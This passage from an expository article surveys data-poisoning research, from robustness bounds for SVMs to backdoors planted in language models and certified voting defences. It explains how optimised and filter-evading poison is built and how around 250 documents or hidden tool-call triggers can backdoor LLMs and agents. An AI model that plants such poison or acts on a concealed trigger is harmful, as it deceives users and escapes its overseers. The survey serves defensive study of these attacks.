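For the predictor to approach the best possible one as data accumulate, Christmann and Steinwart require λ to shrink towards zero, but slowly enough that λ²n still grows. If λ is n^(−1/4), which meets both conditions, increasing the data set from 10,000 items to 100 million lowers λ from 0.1 to 0.01. The bound for a single poisoned item falls from 0.002 to 0.000002, but the bound for 1% poison rises from 0.2 to 2. A growing data set therefore protects against a fixed number of poisoned items, but the guarantee against a fixed share gets weaker.

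The explicit influence formula in the 2007 paper requires a smooth loss, but the bound above does not. Van Messem later used a modified influence function that also handles losses with corners, and found that this function is also bounded for many SVMs with a bounded kernel.

In a small simulation in their 2007 paper, Christmann and Steinwart generated 101 points close to the line y = x, with x between −5 and 5, and then added up to three copies of the point (100, 0). The added points changed the fitted line a lot with a linear kernel, but predictions with a Gaussian kernel stayed stable. They also warned that predictions cannot in general be robust in regions with almost no training data, because a single added point can have a big effect there. An attacker can deliberately target such a region, for example by planning an attack that looks unlike any ordinary request.

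Security researchers cited results of this kind because they offered a way to resist poison during training instead of filtering it out beforehand. *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (2022) states that bounded influence ensures some robustness against small perturbations of the training data and may therefore be desirable against poisoning, which is about as strong a claim as the theorem supports.

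### Finding the most damaging training image

In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), Biggio, Nelson and Laskov used the same kind of derivative for an attack. They searched for the position at which one extra training item would make an SVM produce the most errors. They varied the item's position and kept its weight fixed, whereas the influence function varies the weight of an item at a fixed position. Both derivatives come from requiring that the model stay at its optimum.

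1. Copy an item from one class and give it the label of the other.
2. Train the SVM with this item included.
3. Calculate how the loss on a separate validation set would change if the item moved slightly in each direction.
4. Move it a small step in the direction that raises the loss fastest.
5. Retrain and repeat until the loss stops rising appreciably.

The attack has to move the poisoned item in small steps because an SVM's solution depends only on some of the training items, and the derivative is valid only if a step doesn't change which ones. If the poisoned item moves to where it no longer affects the solution, the attack stops making progress.

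They tested this on pairs of handwritten digits (7 and 1, 9 and 8, 4 and 0), with 100 training images and a linear kernel. In the runs they show, one poisoned image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. A mislabelled image without the optimisation raised it considerably less. The poisoned 7 gradually came to resemble a 1, with its lower stroke straightened. As they added more poisoned images, the average error over repeated runs grew steadily, though individual runs varied a lot.

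This does not contradict the theorem. In the 2007 notation, their SVM had a λ of 0.005, so even with a Gaussian kernel the bound would allow one item in 101 to change outputs by about 4. They used a linear kernel on 784 pixels with values between 0 and 1, for which κ² can be as high as 784. This raises the bound to about 3,100, ignoring the constant offset that an SVM adds to every output. The influence is technically bounded because pixel values are, but the bound is far larger than the target outputs of 1 and −1 used to train an SVM.

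The theorem also limits only the change in f, not the number of errors that result. If many test items have outputs close to zero, a small change in f is enough to misclassify all of them.

The kernel did affect where the attack placed its point in a separate test on artificial two-dimensional data. With the linear kernel, the attack moved the point to the corner of the permitted region, because moving further out always did more damage. With the Gaussian kernel, bounded influence removed the benefit of extreme values, but the attack still found a damaging position inside the region.

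The attacker in these experiments knew the training data and could choose the label. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov acknowledged that attackers often cannot choose the label, for example when a spam filter's users label the messages.

### Coordinated poison that passes the filters

An operator could try to catch such items before training. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested attacks against five common filters, each of which discards the most unusual items:

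- items far from the average of their class
- items far from that average along the line joining the two class averages
- items that a model trained on all the data fits badly
- items far outside the main directions of variation, as in the PCA traffic detector
- items far from their fifth-nearest neighbour

These filters stopped every existing attack that Koh and colleagues tried, because none of those attacks took the filters into account. Their own attacks, which were designed to evade the filters, raised a linear SVM's error rate on Enron emails from 3% to 24% by adding 3% poisoned data. On IMDB film reviews, which the classifier had to label positive or negative, the error rate rose from 12% to 29%. The 3% of poisoned data is measured relative to the clean data, so the contamination fraction ε is about 2.9%.

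The method includes placing many poisoned items at the same point. Six identical items are each at distance zero from their fifth-nearest neighbour, so the last filter doesn't flag them. Clustering also makes the model more likely to fit the items, which lowers their loss, and makes a main direction of variation more likely to pass through them. It needn't weaken the attack. For two-class SVMs and logistic regression, Koh and colleagues proved that two distinct points, one per class and repeated as often as necessary, can produce any model that a more varied set of the same size could, as long as the region that the filters accept is fixed and convex.

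Clusters this small barely affect filters based on averages, so the attacker treats the filters' limits as constraints and looks for the most damaging points that satisfy them. One of the three attacks does this with influence functions, moving the points step by step as Biggio, Nelson and Laskov did, but it is slow on large data sets and sometimes gets stuck. A faster attack first chooses a decoy, a model with many test errors but a low loss on the training data, and then looks for points that would make training produce that model. The poisoned points can have a low loss under the decoy, so discarding badly fitted items does not remove them.

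Koh and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the clean data, the test data and the training procedure. They report that the attacks remain strong when the attacker does not know the test data.

They also found that stronger regularisation can make a classifier easier to poison, which seems to contradict the bound with λ in the denominator. They explain that a heavily regularised model is less able to fit the small group of poisoned items. A large λ also shrinks every output, which may contribute because a smaller change is then enough to reverse a decision. With a very large λ and classes of equal size, the weight vector of a linear SVM points in the same direction as the difference between the two class averages. The spam filter described earlier used this direction, and an attacker could reverse all of its decisions by replacing 10% of the spam.

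### Why estimates for single items fail for groups

The effect of removing a group is commonly estimated by adding up the estimates for its members, but this sum is very inaccurate for clustered poison. Suppose the ridge example contains three copies of the item (10, 0). The curvature is then 340 and θ is 0.18. The formula predicts that removing one copy would raise θ by 0.052, so the sum for all three is 0.16. Removing all three actually raises θ by 1.32, back to 1.5. The estimate is 8.5 times too small, compared with 3.5 times when the data contain only one copy. The error is larger because of masking, since removing one copy changes little while the others remain.

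To estimate the effect of removing a group of training items, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, corrected each item's estimated effect for the curvature that item contributes, then added the estimates. (This is Ittai Rubinstein, not the Rubinstein who worked on ANTIDOTE.) They trained logistic regression on features extracted from images, text and sound, removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training items, and retrained. Ordinary influence functions typically underestimated the effect, while the corrected ones came close to the true values. Rubinstein and Hopkins also added a mislabelled image to a data set of trucks and cars and estimated how removing it would change the prediction for that image. The ordinary estimate was again too small, which could lead a defender to overlook the poison.

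The ordinary formula's error depends on the number of parameters. For logistic regression, the items' shares of the curvature add up to at most the number of parameters. The truck and car data had 2,048 features and 9,600 items, so the average share could reach 21%. Strong regularisation lowers the shares, and in the experiments it made the ordinary formula accurate.

The correction still underestimates the effect of copies. For the three identical items, it raises the estimate from 0.16 to 0.22, still only a sixth of the true change. Rubinstein and Hopkins's theorem assumes that different items contribute curvature in nearly unrelated directions, but identical items contribute it in the same direction. Recalculating the curvature after removing the whole group gives the exact answer for ridge regression, but the defender has to know which group to test.

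### Influence estimates in deep networks

The derivation may not hold for a deep network, because it assumes that training stopped at a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction. A deep network's loss can be flat or curve downwards in some directions, and training often stops before it reaches a minimum. Where the curvature is close to zero, H⁻¹ becomes very large and amplifies small numerical errors. Two training runs on identical data can also produce different models, so some of the apparent effect of removing an item is due to chance. *f-INE* (2025) treats this randomness as a hypothesis-testing problem, and uses instruction data poisoned to change a language model's attitude to Joe Biden and to abortion as a test case.

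Model size is another obstacle. The Hessian of a model with 8 billion parameters has 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, too many to store or invert. Researchers therefore approximate the Hessian, restrict the calculation to a small set of extra parameters added for fine-tuning, or omit the Hessian and compare gradients directly.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, tested whether such estimates can find poison. They fine-tuned three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on ordinary instructions mixed with a small set of poisoned examples. In one test, the poison taught the model to give harmful answers. In another, it installed a backdoor, so that a trigger in the prompt produced the attacker's chosen behaviour more than 99% of the time. Given an example of the bad behaviour, each method then ranked the training items by their estimated contribution to it.

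The table gives the range of scores across the three models. A score of 1 means the poisoned items came first in the ranking, and a random ranking scores roughly the fraction of the data that is poisoned.

| Method | Harmful examples | Backdoor examples |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.09–0.22 | 0.04–0.06 |
| DataInf (a cheaper approximation) | 0.02–0.14 | 0.04–0.07 |
| TracIn (compares gradients, without H) | 0.12–0.26 | 0.05–0.07 |
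| LESS (uses gradients of a few added parameters) | 0.59–0.73 | 0.05–0.11 |
| RepT (uses internal representations) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The influence function was nearly useless for finding the backdoor's poisoned items. For most of the gradient-based methods, around 5% of both the top 50 and the top 250 ranked items were poisoned. That is no better than chance if about 5% of the training data was poisoned.

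RepT, the method that Li and colleagues propose, looks for training items that resemble the example under investigation in both the network's internal state at the end of the prompt and the direction in which that state would have to change to produce the response. This is closer to a similarity search than to an estimate of the effect of retraining. It is very effective when the poisoned items share a trigger with the example. But a defender needs such an example first, and an attacker who knew about the method could try to write poison that looks less like the behaviour it causes. The filters that Koh and colleagues broke had also worked perfectly against attacks that weren't designed to evade them.

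The difficulty seems to extend beyond poisoning. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting the data. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that redundancy lowers the performance of such methods, based on tests with models fine-tuned on invented facts so that the source of each fact was certain. The effect of redundancy resembles the problem with identical items in the ridge example. *Under the Influence* (2026) points out that earlier tests on pretraining data didn't explicitly check whether the highest-scoring items were related to the behaviour in question. An item can score highly because it shares some other feature with the query.

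These estimates may still be more useful to attackers than to defenders. Rosser and colleagues' 2026 paper *From Reweighting to Rewriting* uses influence functions to choose and alter existing training examples for a targeted poisoning attack called Infusion. An attacker needs only a few changes that work and can test them on a copy of the model. A defender has to find the poisoned examples in the whole training set, and checking the influence ranking by retraining without each example would take too much computation.

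## Later guarantees: bounded error, certified counts and poisoned language models

Defenders who cannot find the poisoned items can still try to limit the damage. Since 2016, researchers have measured tolerance in ways that the breakdown point doesn't cover. Some prove a limit on the error when a given fraction of the data is contaminated, or prove that a prediction will stay the same despite a stated number of changes to the training data. Others measure how many poisoned items an attack needs to succeed.

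### The median in many dimensions

When each item is a list of numbers, a simple way to find a robust centre is to take the median of each coordinate separately. This coordinate-wise median keeps the median's breakdown point of one half, because an attacker who controls fewer than half of the items controls fewer than half of the values in every coordinate. But small errors in each coordinate can add up to a large total error when there are many coordinates.

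Suppose the clean data are standard normal in each of d independent coordinates, and 10% of the training data is poisoned. The poison can raise the median of one coordinate by up to 0.14, according to the median's maximum bias curve. Each poisoned item has a value in every coordinate, so the same 10% can shift all d medians at once, which moves the estimated centre a distance of up to 0.14√d.

| Dimensions | Shift of the coordinate-wise median at 10% contamination |
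|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 |
| 7 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 14 |

The clean data have a standard deviation of 1 along the line on which the centre moves, so a shift of 14 is 14 standard deviations. The poisoned items also need not be unusually far from the true centre. With 10,000 dimensions, an item with the value 1 in every coordinate lies 100 from the true centre, which is also the typical distance of a clean item.

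Statisticians had estimators without this defect, such as the Tukey median, a point chosen so that any plane through it leaves as much of the data as possible on each side. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) reports that an estimator can easily be both robust and fast in one dimension, but that in high dimensions the provably robust ones were hard to compute and the usual shortcuts worked poorly.

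### Using the variance to expose the poison

Two groups found efficient methods in 2016, both based on the observation that poison which shifts the mean also changes the variance. In the example with 10,000 dimensions, the poison looks ordinary in each coordinate. But along the diagonal, where clean data have a standard deviation of 1, the poison lies at 100 and raises the variance from 1 to about 900.

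The same calculation limits the damage in any direction:

1. If the poison lies on average a distance m from the clean centre, it shifts the mean by εm.
2. It also adds at least ε(1 − ε)m² to the variance in that direction.
3. With ε = 10%, suppose the total variance is at most 1.1 in every direction. Then 0.9 + 0.09m² ≤ 1.1, so m is at most 1.49 and the mean has moved by at most 0.15.

*Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2016) gives a method that finds the direction in which the data have the largest variance. If that variance is too high, the method removes items that lie far out in that direction, and repeats. When the clean items follow a normal distribution, a known share of them lies beyond any given distance, so if many more items than that lie beyond it, most of them must be poison. The final error is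 at most a constant times ε√ln(1/ε), whatever the dimension.

Lai, Rao and Vempala (2016), in *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance*, first give less weight to distant items. They then use the ordinary mean in the half of the directions with the least variance, where poison cannot have shifted it much, and repeat this on the other half. With d = 10,000 dimensions, this takes about 13 rounds. The errors from different rounds are at right angles, so the total error grows with the square root of the number of rounds, which makes it proportional to √log d instead of √d.

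Both results need assumptions that a breakdown point doesn't. The sharpest bound of Diakonikolas and colleagues is for normal clean data with a known covariance, and it holds only when the contaminated fraction is below some small constant, not for every fraction up to one half. Lai and colleagues also allow distributions with a bounded fourth moment, which rules out very heavy tails, but the error is larger. Both need more clean items than dimensions, because otherwise the clean sample's own variance would be too erratic to be informative.

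Real traffic is rarely normally distributed, and weaker assumptions give weaker guarantees. Suppose an operator knows only that the clean variance is at most 1 in every direction, and a share ε of the data lies at distance 1/√ε from the rest, which is centered at zero. The true mean is about √ε if those points are legitimate and zero if they are poison, and the data cannot be used to tell which. At 10% contamination the two means are 0.32 apart, so some error is unavoidable.

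### Certifying a whole classifier

*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) bounds the damage to a classifier instead of a mean. The defender discards every item outside a fixed region and trains the classifier on the rest by minimising a loss.

1. Pick any model. Let A be its average loss on the clean data and B the highest loss it could have on any item the filter allows.
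2. If an attacker adds m items to n clean ones, this model's total loss is at most nA + mB.
3. Training finds the model with the lowest total loss, so the trained model's total is no higher than this. Losses are never negative, so its average loss on the clean items is at most A + (m/n)B.

For example, if A is 0.1, B is 4 and the attacker adds 3% poison, the clean loss is at most 0.22. Every misclassified item has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the classifier gets at most 22% of the clean training items wrong. The defender can search for the model that minimizes this bound.

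The bound covers every attack that passes the filter, known or unknown. To extend it to new data, Steinhardt and colleagues assumed that the training set is large enough for training and test losses to agree, and that the filter discards no important clean items. A simple filter protected a classifier that distinguished two handwritten digits, but on IMDB film reviews an attack with 3% poison raised the error rate from 12% to 23%. So the tolerance depends on the data as well as the learning method.

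### Certifying one prediction by a vote

Levine and Feizi's *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) certifies individual predictions, which is useful because average accuracy reveals little about whether one particular virus will go undetected. The certificates assume nothing about how the data are distributed. The defender splits the training set into k partitions, trains a separate model on each, and lets the models vote. A fixed function of each item's content determines its partition, so adding or removing one item changes only one partition and at most one vote.

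Suppose 50 spam filters vote on an email, and 36 vote "spam" and 14 "legitimate". Ties go to "legitimate". In the worst case, each change to the training data moves one vote across, which narrows the gap by two. After ten changes the vote is 26 to 24 and the email is still spam. An eleventh makes it 25 to 25, and the tie rule reverses the decision. In general, the prediction survives

⌊(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up − t) / 2⌋

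changes, where t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down. Here that is (36 − 14 − 1)/2 = 10.5, or 10.

An attacker who can only add data can therefore add ten items without changing this result. Altering an existing item counts as two changes, because it removes the old version from one partition and may put the new one in another, so the result stays the same with up to five altered items.

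The table shows results for images. The median tolerance is the number of changes at which half of the test images are still both correctly classified and certified.

| Training set | Partitions | Accuracy without poison | Median tolerance | Share of the training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 | 0.75% |
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 | 0.85% |
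| 50,000 photos (CIFAR-10) | 50 | 70.2% | 9 | 0.018% |
| 50,000 photos (CIFAR-10) | 250 | 55.7% | 5 | 0.010% |
| 39,209 traffic signs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 | 0.051% |

No certificate can exceed half the number of partitions, so a defender wants many partitions, but adding more leaves less data for each model. With 3,000 partitions, each digit model learns from only 20 images, which is enough for a useful vote because digits are easy to classify. Photos are harder, and going from 50 partitions to 250 lowered both accuracy and tolerance to poisoning.

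*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) generalizes this pattern. It conjectures that if the most data-efficient learner needs n clean items to get a prediction right, then a training set of N items can tolerate N/n poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. If this is true, voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided the voters are as data-efficient as possible. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) obtained somewhat larger certificates by using each item to train several voters.

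The certificate also covers attacks in which a trigger in the test item activates the poison. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) states that this holds only if the trigger has no effect on a model trained on clean data.

### Certificates in 2026

Levine and Feizi's worst case assumes that one changed item reverses a model's vote, which rarely happens. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) calculate how many labels an attacker must change in each partition to reverse its model's vote, then find the fewest changes that would alter the overall result. If every "spam" model in the earlier example needed four changed labels, reversing 11 of them would take 44, so the overall result would survive 43.

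On CIFAR-10, ten partitions analysed this way withstood a median of up to 26.5% more changed labels than 1,000 partitions under the old rule, so hundreds of models may not be necessary. However, the certificate covers only changed labels, and the exact calculation applies to networks so wide that they behave like kernel methods. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extended voting certificates to graphs, in which items are linked, by putting each link or label in exactly one partition.

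Language models are harder to certify because they produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a change in one token affects all the later ones. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) distinguish two guarantees. "Stability" means the attacker cannot change the output at all, and "validity" means the attacker cannot produce a particular harmful output. Validity is often the more important guarantee, since most changes of wording are harmless.

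They split 50,000 examples of software tool use into 500 partitions and fine-tuned a small language model on each. In the median test case, an attacker needed at least 249 changes, or 0.5% of the data, to make the ensemble call a different tool. This is close to the limit of 250, so the models must have been nearly unanimous. But they chose the right tool only 67% of the time, and a certificate applies to wrong answers as well as right ones. Running all 500 models in turn on one graphics processor also raised the response time from 0.3 seconds to 150 seconds.

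The guarantees are weaker for free text. With human preference data split into 20 partitions, basic voting guaranteed that an average of about six tokens would stay the same after one change to the data, and less than one token after nine changes.

These certificates cover only the fine-tuning data. The 500 models started from the same pretrained model, so poison in its pretraining data could affect every vote. To protect pretraining by voting, a developer would have to pretrain many models on separate parts of the corpus, which would be very expensive and would probably make each model much worse.

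### About 250 documents, whatever the size of the model

Pretraining data come largely from the public web, where anyone can publish. Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) tested whether the percentage matters. The work was a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

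The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest model saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. These documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text. They ran each combination three times, which made 72 models.

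The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but did not work reliably at any size with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual training data but only 0.00016% of the largest's. "Near-constant" is a fair description, although Anthropic's charts show that with 250 documents the effect appeared latest in the smallest model and ended up about half as strong there as in the others.

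Further experiments supported the same conclusion. Souly and colleagues resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters, using poisoned data that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack's success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, even as their share varied from 0.1% to 5%. When they fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters to obey harmful requests after a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

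The main experiment tested only one simple behaviour, in models much smaller than the leading ones. It did not establish whether such a backdoor survives the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Anthropic says an attacker's main difficulty is getting any chosen text into the training set, not the number of documents needed.

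### More complex behaviours need more poison

Later experiments suggest that the number of poisoned documents required depends heavily on the behaviour. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make an AI agent carry out an attacker's command. Poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data worked, and the backdoor survived all the later training without reducing the model's general ability. With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor never worked after the later training. Single runs with 50,000 gave success rates from under 1% to 21%, with no clear relation to the model's size or the share of poison. It is therefore still unclear whether the count or the share matters for this behaviour.

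*SilentCall* (2026) varied the amounts of clean and poisoned fine-tuning data separately, in 161 runs on a model with 4 billion parameters. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced the backdoor, a hidden tool call, even when those examples made up 49% of the data. The backdoor became common at about 1,000 poisoned examples. Near the threshold, the outcome depended on the random seed.

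The evidence on whether larger models are more vulnerable to poisoning is mixed. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, backdoors were more successful in larger models. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues found the opposite in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), for poison that made a model favour one named entity over another. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect after instruction tuning, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. Later training may correct a general bias more easily than a response to a rare trigger, because ordinary training examples can contradict the bias.

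### Why clean data do not dilute a trigger

When an attacker adds poisoned items to a dataset, each clean item reduces their effect on the mean, so doubling the clean data roughly halves the shift. Clean text that never contains the trigger doesn't weaken a language model's response to the trigger in this way.

The ridge regression from earlier can illustrate this. Give it a second input t, which is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, with its own coefficient β. Suppose m poisoned items teach the model to raise its output by s whenever t is 1, and the rest of the model already fits. Training then minimises

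½m(s − β)² + ½λβ²

and the solution is β = ms/(m + λ). With λ = 100, the model learns 50% of the attacker's change from 100 poisoned items, 71% from 250 and 83% from 500. The number of clean items doesn't appear, because t is 0 in all of them. If the operator raised λ in proportion to the size of the data set, the attacker's count would have to rise in proportion too.

The regression shows how the number of poisoned examples can matter even when their share of the training data does not. But a language model is much more complicated, and its backdoor appears fairly suddenly instead of growing smoothly. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data to learn the backdoor.

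A fixed percentage is therefore a poor unit of tolerance. Suppose a developer requires models to withstand poisoning of 0.001% of their training data. For the model with 600 million parameters, this is about 71 documents of average length, fewer than the 100 that failed to poison it. For the model with 13 billion, it is about 1,550 documents, six times the 250 that succeeded. The smaller model would probably pass and the larger would fail, although 250 documents are enough to poison either.

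The near-constant count applies to ordinary training, in which a single model learns from all the data. With voting, a defender who has ten times as much data can train ten times as many models on partitions of the same size, which raises the certified count about tenfold if the votes split in the same proportions.

### Why a working trigger is not a breakdown

A model with a backdoor still works normally on ordinary text, so it has not broken down in the classical sense, and the backdoor is hard to notice. The model also passes Xuming He's test for classifiers, because it does far better than random guessing on ordinary inputs.

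Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, analyze a classifier with a single neuron. They show mathematically that if the trigger is unrelated to the features that separate the classes, the poison reduces accuracy on clean items only in proportion to the square of its share of the training data. At a share of 0.1%, the reduction is about a millionth times a constant. The attack can still succeed on items that contain the trigger.

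If breakdown were defined only for the model's response to the trigger, the breakdown point would be close to zero for nearly any flexible model trained in the ordinary way, because clean data contain almost no information about that response. This is an extreme case of the problem Christmann and Steinwart warned about in regions with almost no training data.

For general damage, the share of poison is still a sensible unit. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained language models on data with a larger share of poison and no trigger, and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The damage rose roughly as a power of ε. The influence function predicts that a smooth model's parameters move in proportion to ε. Because they start at the minimum of the clean loss, the loss should rise in proportion to ε². The measured exponents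 were not whole numbers and changed with model size and training length, so a developer could not simply apply the tolerance measured on a small model to a large one.
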